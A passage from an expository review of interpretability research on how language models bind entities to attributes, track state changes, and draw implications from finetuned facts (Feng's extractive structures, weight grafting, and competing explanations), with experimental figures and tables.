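They tested this on a real model, Pythia-1.4B, by training one decoder on the final activations and another on the scores. At the end of pretraining, they found no advantage for the activation decoder on questions the model got wrong. The test used one small model and few training examples, so it could have missed a modest advantage.

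The same caution applies to propositional probes, which are mainly compared with the model's chosen answers. Under a prompt injection, the model's scores for all the possible answers might also reveal the right statement. If so, the probes would still show that the model represented the text correctly, but monitoring the model might not require access to its activations.

### Larger vocabularies and richer relations

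A propositional probe can find only words on its lists, and it has only three predicates: LivesIn, WorksAs and LikesToEat. It infers the predicate from the category of the word, which fails when two predicates share a category. For example, if Alice was born in Spain and lives in France, the probe cannot distinguish her country of birth from her country of residence.

Dai and colleagues found that activations encode a number for the relation as well as one for the entity, which may offer a remedy. They could read both numbers almost perfectly using two to five directions. The relation numbers give the order in which relations appear, so a probe would still need some way to tell that the second relation is, say, residence.

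Adding a new category takes labelled examples, a word list and a threshold, but not a new binding subspace. The researchers computed the Hessian only from sentences about countries, and the resulting subspace also worked for foods, occupations and genders. Computing the Hessian took about five hours, and no experiment needed more than four A100 GPUs. A different model needs its own Hessian. The researchers got mostly similar results on Llama-2-13b-chat, but this is a limited replication because both models are versions of Llama 2.

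Word order is another difficulty. Some texts named two friends, Alice and then Bob, but gave Bob's country first. On these texts, the probes got both countries right only 44% of the time. Pairing at random would give 25%, and pairing strictly by order would give 0%, so the subspace seems to encode a mixture of order and meaning. Accuracy rose to 76% when the researchers required each country to go to a different person.

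*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) decodes relations between entities, such as who is whose mother or which object is to the left of another. The probe is a trained projection in which the distance between two entities indicates whether they are related and the direction from one to the other indicates how. In the middle layers of Llama3-8B, the rank correlation between decoded and true values was about 0.8 for distances and 0.5 to 0.7 for relation types.

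The projection also worked, less accurately, for names it was not trained on. Pushing activations along its directions changed the probability of a correct answer, so the model seems to use those directions. The method did much worse on larger structures. For social interactions and metro maps, adding two entities cut the score for relation types by more than half. The method covers a wider range of relations than propositional probes do, but it has the same difficulty with scale.

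### When the situation changes

All the texts in Feng's experiments describe a fixed situation. The assembly procedure adds a statement for every attribute it finds and never removes one, so if a text said that Alice moved from France to Peru, it would list both countries. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt mention handling changes of state as future work.

The difficulty may lie in the models as well as the probes. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, used texts in which people put objects into seven boxes, remove them and move them around. The researchers trained probes on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the last token before the answer. Probes for the location of every object scored below 0.3 on the objects in the text, with chance at about 0.12. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question scored nearly 0.9, with chance at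 about 0.5. Apparently, the model doesn't keep an up-to-date picture of all the boxes but gathers the relevant facts once the question names a box.

This is compatible with the results for fixed situations, because propositional probes read each fact at its own token and don't need one token to encode the whole scene. But it is evidence against a complete world state that a monitor could read at any moment.

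Tang and colleagues also found a case in which the information the model uses is misleading. The model marks a removed object as gone in general, instead of gone from a particular box. When a text said to remove a hat from Box 0 although the hat was in Box 3, CodeLlama-13B wrongly omitted it from the contents of Box 3 in 84% of tests, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. Probes at CodeLlama-13B's token for the box number could read which object had been removed from which box. Erasing that information did not bring the removed object back into the model's answer, but erasing the mark at the object's token did.

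## Why finetuned facts carry over to their implications

The last of Feng's three first-author papers is about facts a model learns in finetuning, rather than facts in its input. Feng and colleagues finetune a model on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", and it can then answer "Japanese" when asked which language people speak in John Doe's city. This is puzzling because finetuning only trained the model to produce "Tokyo" after "John Doe lives in". The resulting change in the weights could have been useless for any other question.

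Models finetuned on a fact can sometimes infer its implications. Researchers call this *out-of-context reasoning*, because the model uses a fact that is not in its input. It doesn't always work. Models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", which is known as the *reversal curse*. Feng and colleagues treat out-of-context reasoning as a communication problem, in which finetuning must store the fact in the weights in a form that the rest of the model can use later.

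They studied implications that combine one new fact with one the model knows from pretraining. Each of their two main datasets has 20 invented people and 20 real cities:

- In the *first-hop* set, the new fact is the first step. The model learns that John Doe lives in Tokyo and already knows that people there speak Japanese.
- In the *second-hop* set, the new fact is the second step. The model learns that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, and the test asks for the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji Temple.

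The researchers ranked the 20 possible answers by the probability the model gave each one. A rank of 0 means the right answer came first, and guessing gives 9.5 on average. In OLMo-7b, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, finetuning on the facts alone lowered the mean rank of the right answer for the implications from 9.25 to 0.00 in the first-hop set and from 9.50 to 1.80 in the second-hop set.

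### Three roles in an extractive structure

Feng and colleagues propose that three groups of components produce such an answer. Each component is an attention head or MLP layer at a particular layer and token. *Informative* components store the new fact as a change in their weights, so they turn "John Doe" into "Tokyo". *Upstream* components process the question and pass a representation of John Doe to the informative components. *Downstream* components turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese". The upstream and downstream components can work with the weights they had before finetuning.

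Each role has its own causal test. Let R be the log probability of the right answer in the original model, W<sub>C</sub> the original weights of component C, and W′<sub>C</sub> its finetuned weights. The informative score is

I<sub>C</sub> = R[W<sub>C</sub> ← W′<sub>C</sub>] − R

This is the gain from giving one component its finetuned weights and leaving the rest of the model alone. For the downstream score, the component keeps its original weights but receives the input z′<sub>C</sub> that it would get in the finetuned model:

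D<sub>C</sub> = R[y<sub>C</sub> ← f<sub>C</sub>(z′<sub>C</sub>, W<sub>C</sub>)] − R

Here f<sub>C</sub> is the component's computation and y<sub>C</sub> is its output. A high score means that the component does something useful with the new information. A component's importance is how much R falls when a constant average replaces its output. The upstream score is the component's importance when all later layers have their finetuned weights, minus its importance when they have their original weights.

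Running every intervention separately would take a lot of computation, so the researchers estimated the scores from gradients and used a further approximation for the upstream score. The resulting map of components is therefore approximate and needs to be checked with direct tests.

### Early and late layers

In the first-hop set, the informative components were mainly early and middle MLP layers at the tokens of the person's name. The downstream components were late MLP layers and attention heads at the last token of the question. In the second-hop set, the upstream components were early and middle MLP layers at the landmark's name, and late MLP layers at the last token stored the new fact. Late attention heads stored some of the new information in both sets.

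This pattern makes sense because a model runs through its layers in a fixed order. To name John Doe's language, it must retrieve Tokyo early enough for later layers to look up Japanese. To name the mayor of the temple's city, it must first identify the city as Tokyo, so a copy of the mayor's name in a layer before that point doesn't help.

Feng and colleagues tested this by freezing part of OLMo-7b during finetuning. The table gives mean ranks, where lower is better.

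| Layers free to change | First-hop facts | First-hop implications | Second-hop facts | Second-hop implications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| None | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

The model learned the facts perfectly with either part frozen, so a test of the facts alone would have missed the difference. The model even did better on second-hop implications when only the last eight layers could change, probably because ordinary finetuning puts too little of the fact there. Consistent with this, when the researchers finetuned all layers and then reset the first 24, the mean rank of first-hop facts rose to 5.10, but resetting the last eight left it at 0.00.

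The result matters for knowledge editing, in which researchers change a fact by altering a few chosen weights. An edit confined to early layers could update the model's answer about John Doe's language but not its answer about the temple. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend editing facts throughout the model.

In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) found independent evidence that models retrieve finetuned facts in two places. They finetuned four models on invented facts about films and actors, then ran the original models but switched to the finetuned weights at selected tokens. Switching at the first actor's name and at the last token recovered nearly all of the finetuned performance, and in some cases one of the two was enough. Switching at all the other tokens instead recovered almost nothing. The experiment covers only direct recall, so it does not test which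 implications each location allows.

### How a model could learn the structures

Finetuning on John Doe's city can't have taught the model to look up the city's language, so that ability must come from earlier training. Feng and colleagues suggest that it forms when a model is trained on an implication of a fact it has already learned. Suppose a model has learned where a certain person lives and is then trained on the statement that people in that person's city speak Japanese. It can memorise the statement, or learn to retrieve the city and convert it into a language. Learning the conversion would also help with other people in the same city.

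Two predictions follow. If every implication comes before the corresponding fact in training, the model has no fact to retrieve yet, so it can only memorise the implications, and it should later fail to draw implications from new facts. If the model learns the facts first, the weight change from training on the implications should contain the conversion from fact to implication. Adding that change to a model with different facts should produce the implications of those facts.

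To test the first prediction, the researchers invented a kind of implication that the model could not have seen. They assigned an animal to each of 20 cities, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained OLMo-7b on such facts and implications for 80 names, showing it each sentence eight times, in one of three orders: facts first, implications first, or mixed. They then finetuned it on "dax" facts for 20 new names and tested it on the corresponding animals.

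The model generalised much better after the facts-first and mixed orders than after the implications-first order, although it had learned the facts and implications for the 80 names in all three. It still improved slightly after the implications-first order, which Feng and colleagues attribute to another, unknown mechanism. Recency might also contribute to the difference, because the implications-first model was trained only on facts at the end.

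The second experiment, *weight grafting*, helps to rule that out. It has four steps:

1. Train a model on the facts F, giving weights W<sub>F</sub>, and then on their implications, giving W<sub>F,Impl</sub>.
2. Take the difference W<sub>F,Impl</sub> − W<sub>F</sub>, which should contain the conversion from cities to animals.
3. Train another copy of the original model on counterfactual facts F′, in which the same names have different cities.
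4. Add the difference to this copy: W<sub>graft</sub> = W<sub>F′</sub> + W<sub>F,Impl</sub> − W<sub>F</sub>.

If John Doe was in Tokyo in F and is in Paris in F′, the grafted model should give him the animal for Paris. As a control, the researchers grafted the change from training the original model on the same implications without the facts. The table again gives mean ranks.

| Model | Counterfactual implications | Original implications | Counterfactual facts |
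|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual facts only | 9.13 | 8.55 | 0.00 |
| With graft | 1.13 | 3.30 | 0.10 |
| With control graft | 8.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

This is the strongest evidence in the paper. Both grafts come from a final stage of training on the same implications, and they differ only in whether the model already knew the facts. The model mostly memorised the answers if it didn't know the facts. If it did, it mostly learned a conversion that worked on other facts, though the rank of 3.30 shows that it also memorised some of the original answers.

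The link between the graft and particular components is much weaker. Feng and colleagues expected the components that mattered in the graft to have high downstream scores. The two measures correlated, but with an r² of only 0.10 for MLP layers and 0.07 for attention heads.

### How far the account reaches

The effects depend on the training settings. At a learning rate of 0.00001, OLMo-7b learned the facts but generalised worse than at 0.000003. The main experiments use settings at which the effect appeared most reliably. Llama 3-8b, Gemma 2-9b and Qwen 2-7b showed the same effects more weakly. In some of their runs the implications-first order did as well as the facts-first order, and their grafts carried over more of the original implications.

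The training on invented animals is also only a stand-in for pretraining. OLMo-7b had already learned to combine facts during pretraining, before it was trained on the 80 names. The experiments show that a pretrained model can acquire a new extractive structure this way, but it is still a conjecture that its existing ones arose the same way.

A further limit is that the 20 new test names were paired with cities used in training, so the model had already practised getting from each city to its animal. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy, and asked questions such as when someone's friend was born.

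The GPT-2 models reached an accuracy of 0.76 on new questions about people who had appeared in two-step examples in pretraining. For people who had appeared only in simple biographies, accuracy stayed at 0.01 to 0.02 under all nine ways of adding two-step examples. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations for particular people and did not learn a reusable method of combining facts.

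This seems to contradict Feng's account, but in the biographies, the friend who linked the two steps had also never appeared in a two-step example, whereas Feng's cities had. Both results would make sense if a model learns separately for each linking entity how to get from it to the answer. An extractive structure would then work for a new resident of Tokyo but perhaps not for a new city.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) found a similar limit in larger models, including GPT-4o. The models could often combine a finetuned fact with one from pretraining, as in Feng's experiments. When the two facts came from separate finetuning documents, the models did no better than chance unless they could write out their reasoning. Finetuning on 450 worked examples of the same kind of question did not help.

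Balesni and colleagues also trained the first facts into the early layers of Llama 3 8B and the second into later ones. The model still failed, so putting the facts in the right order of layers is not enough. They caution that Feng's results cover only a narrow range of entities, since both datasets link people and cities.

Both plain facts and reasoning examples seem to matter when models learn to combine facts. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) tested models on chains of relationships between people, including combinations withheld from the reasoning examples. A mixture of the two kinds of data beat either alone in every reported setting. This fits Feng's hypothesis, though the study did not test the order of the data.

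### A rival explanation from co-occurrence

In *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025), Huang, Zhu and colleagues, again including Russell, offer an explanation that doesn't require a second lookup. They finetuned five models on facts about invented people and gave the implications for only a fifth of those people. The models learned to infer that people in Paris speak French, but many also learned arbitrary links, such as between a country and a programming language. When sports were paired arbitrarily with music, the correct answer's mean rank, counting from 0, was between 0.17 and 1.28, while guessing among the five musical answers would give 2. The effect was not universal, since Qwen-2-7B had a mean rank of 3.63 for countries paired with programming languages.

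Huang and colleagues explain this with a model that has a single attention layer. Two matrices in that layer, W<sub>O</sub> and W<sub>V</sub>, jointly determine what the model outputs about a person. They prove that when gradient descent trains the two separately, it favours a product with a small *nuclear norm*, the sum of its singular values. Such a solution reuses patterns, so people who share a city come to share its implication. The right answer then beats every other answer by a margin of at least

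min(√(m<sub>train</sub> / m<sub>test</sub>), 1)

where m<sub>train</sub> is the number of people per city with both fact and implication in training, and m<sub>test</sub> the number with only the fact. One person of the first kind and three of the second already guarantee a margin of 0.58. If a single matrix replaces the two, the model can express exactly the same functions, but its margin over the other possible implications is zero.

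This theory is an alternative to Feng's explanation of the invented-animals results, where the training data also included names with both a fact and an implication. It doesn't explain why the order of training matters, because it describes the solution that training approaches when all the data are available together. It also doesn't cover the first-hop experiment, in which finetuning included no implications. But it could explain the generalisation that remained when the model was trained on the implications first.

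### Which stored knowledge a model can use

A model can also reproduce a fact from its training data but fail to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained models on invented biographies until the models could reproduce the text almost perfectly, then finetuned them on questions about half of the people. The models scored zero on questions about the other half unless the pretraining data had presented the facts in varied ways.

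Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, derive conditions for success in a simplified model with one attention layer and one MLP layer. In their model, pretraining stores each fact together with the phrasings in which it appeared, such as "was born in" or "comes from". Finetuning then links the question format to those phrasings, and the model can answer about facts that finetuning never mentioned. If finetuning covers n facts, each with K phrasings in pretraining, out of |R| possible phrasings, the error is at most

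|R| exp(−nK² / 2|R|²)

once n is large enough relative to |R|. Doubling the number of finetuned facts doubles the exponent, while doubling the phrasings per fact quadruples it. With too little coverage, the facts can remain stored but out of reach. Experiments with GPT-2 showed the predicted trends.

The theory is compatible with Feng's account but gives it little direct support. Xu and Chen study how finetuning gives access to facts learned in pretraining, whereas Feng studies how mechanisms learned in pretraining give access to facts learned in finetuning. Xu and Chen's model also makes a single lookup and relies on idealised assumptions, such as token vectors that are all at right angles, so it can't explain why early and late storage support different implications.

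A simpler mechanism may be enough for some kinds of out-of-context reasoning. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Engels and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on the distances and directions from an unnamed "City 12345" to known cities, then tested whether it could identify the city and answer questions about it. Adding one trained vector to the activations at the code name worked at least as well as finetuning. They suggest that the vector moves the activations toward a concept the model already has, which existing components then process. Those components resemble Feng's downstream components, but the stored information is much simpler.

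Mehri and Schütze (2026) refine Feng's hypothesis most directly in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took facts that models had learned in pretraining, such as that Paris is in Europe, and assigned a random animal to each continent. They then finetuned a model on examples such as "Paris → crab", without revealing the rule, and tested whether it also gave "crab" for Munich. This closely resembles Feng's facts-first order, because the model is trained on consequences of facts it has already learned, but the facts about the test cities come from pretraining instead of finetuning.

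Generalisation varied widely across 70 relations. It was stronger where a linear probe could more accurately read the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's activations before finetuning. Probe accuracy predicted generalisation better than knowledge of the original facts did, with a correlation between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for recall, the numbers of answers and training examples, and how often the subjects occur in text.

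Mehri and Schütze class Feng's implications as entailment, where the conclusion must be true if the facts are, and the ones they study as statistical generalisation. Their evidence is correlational, and they did not test newly finetuned facts. Feng hypothesises that a model can learn to extract a fact once it knows it. If Mehri and Schütze's result applies to newly finetuned facts, the model must also store the fact in a form that is easy to read linearly.
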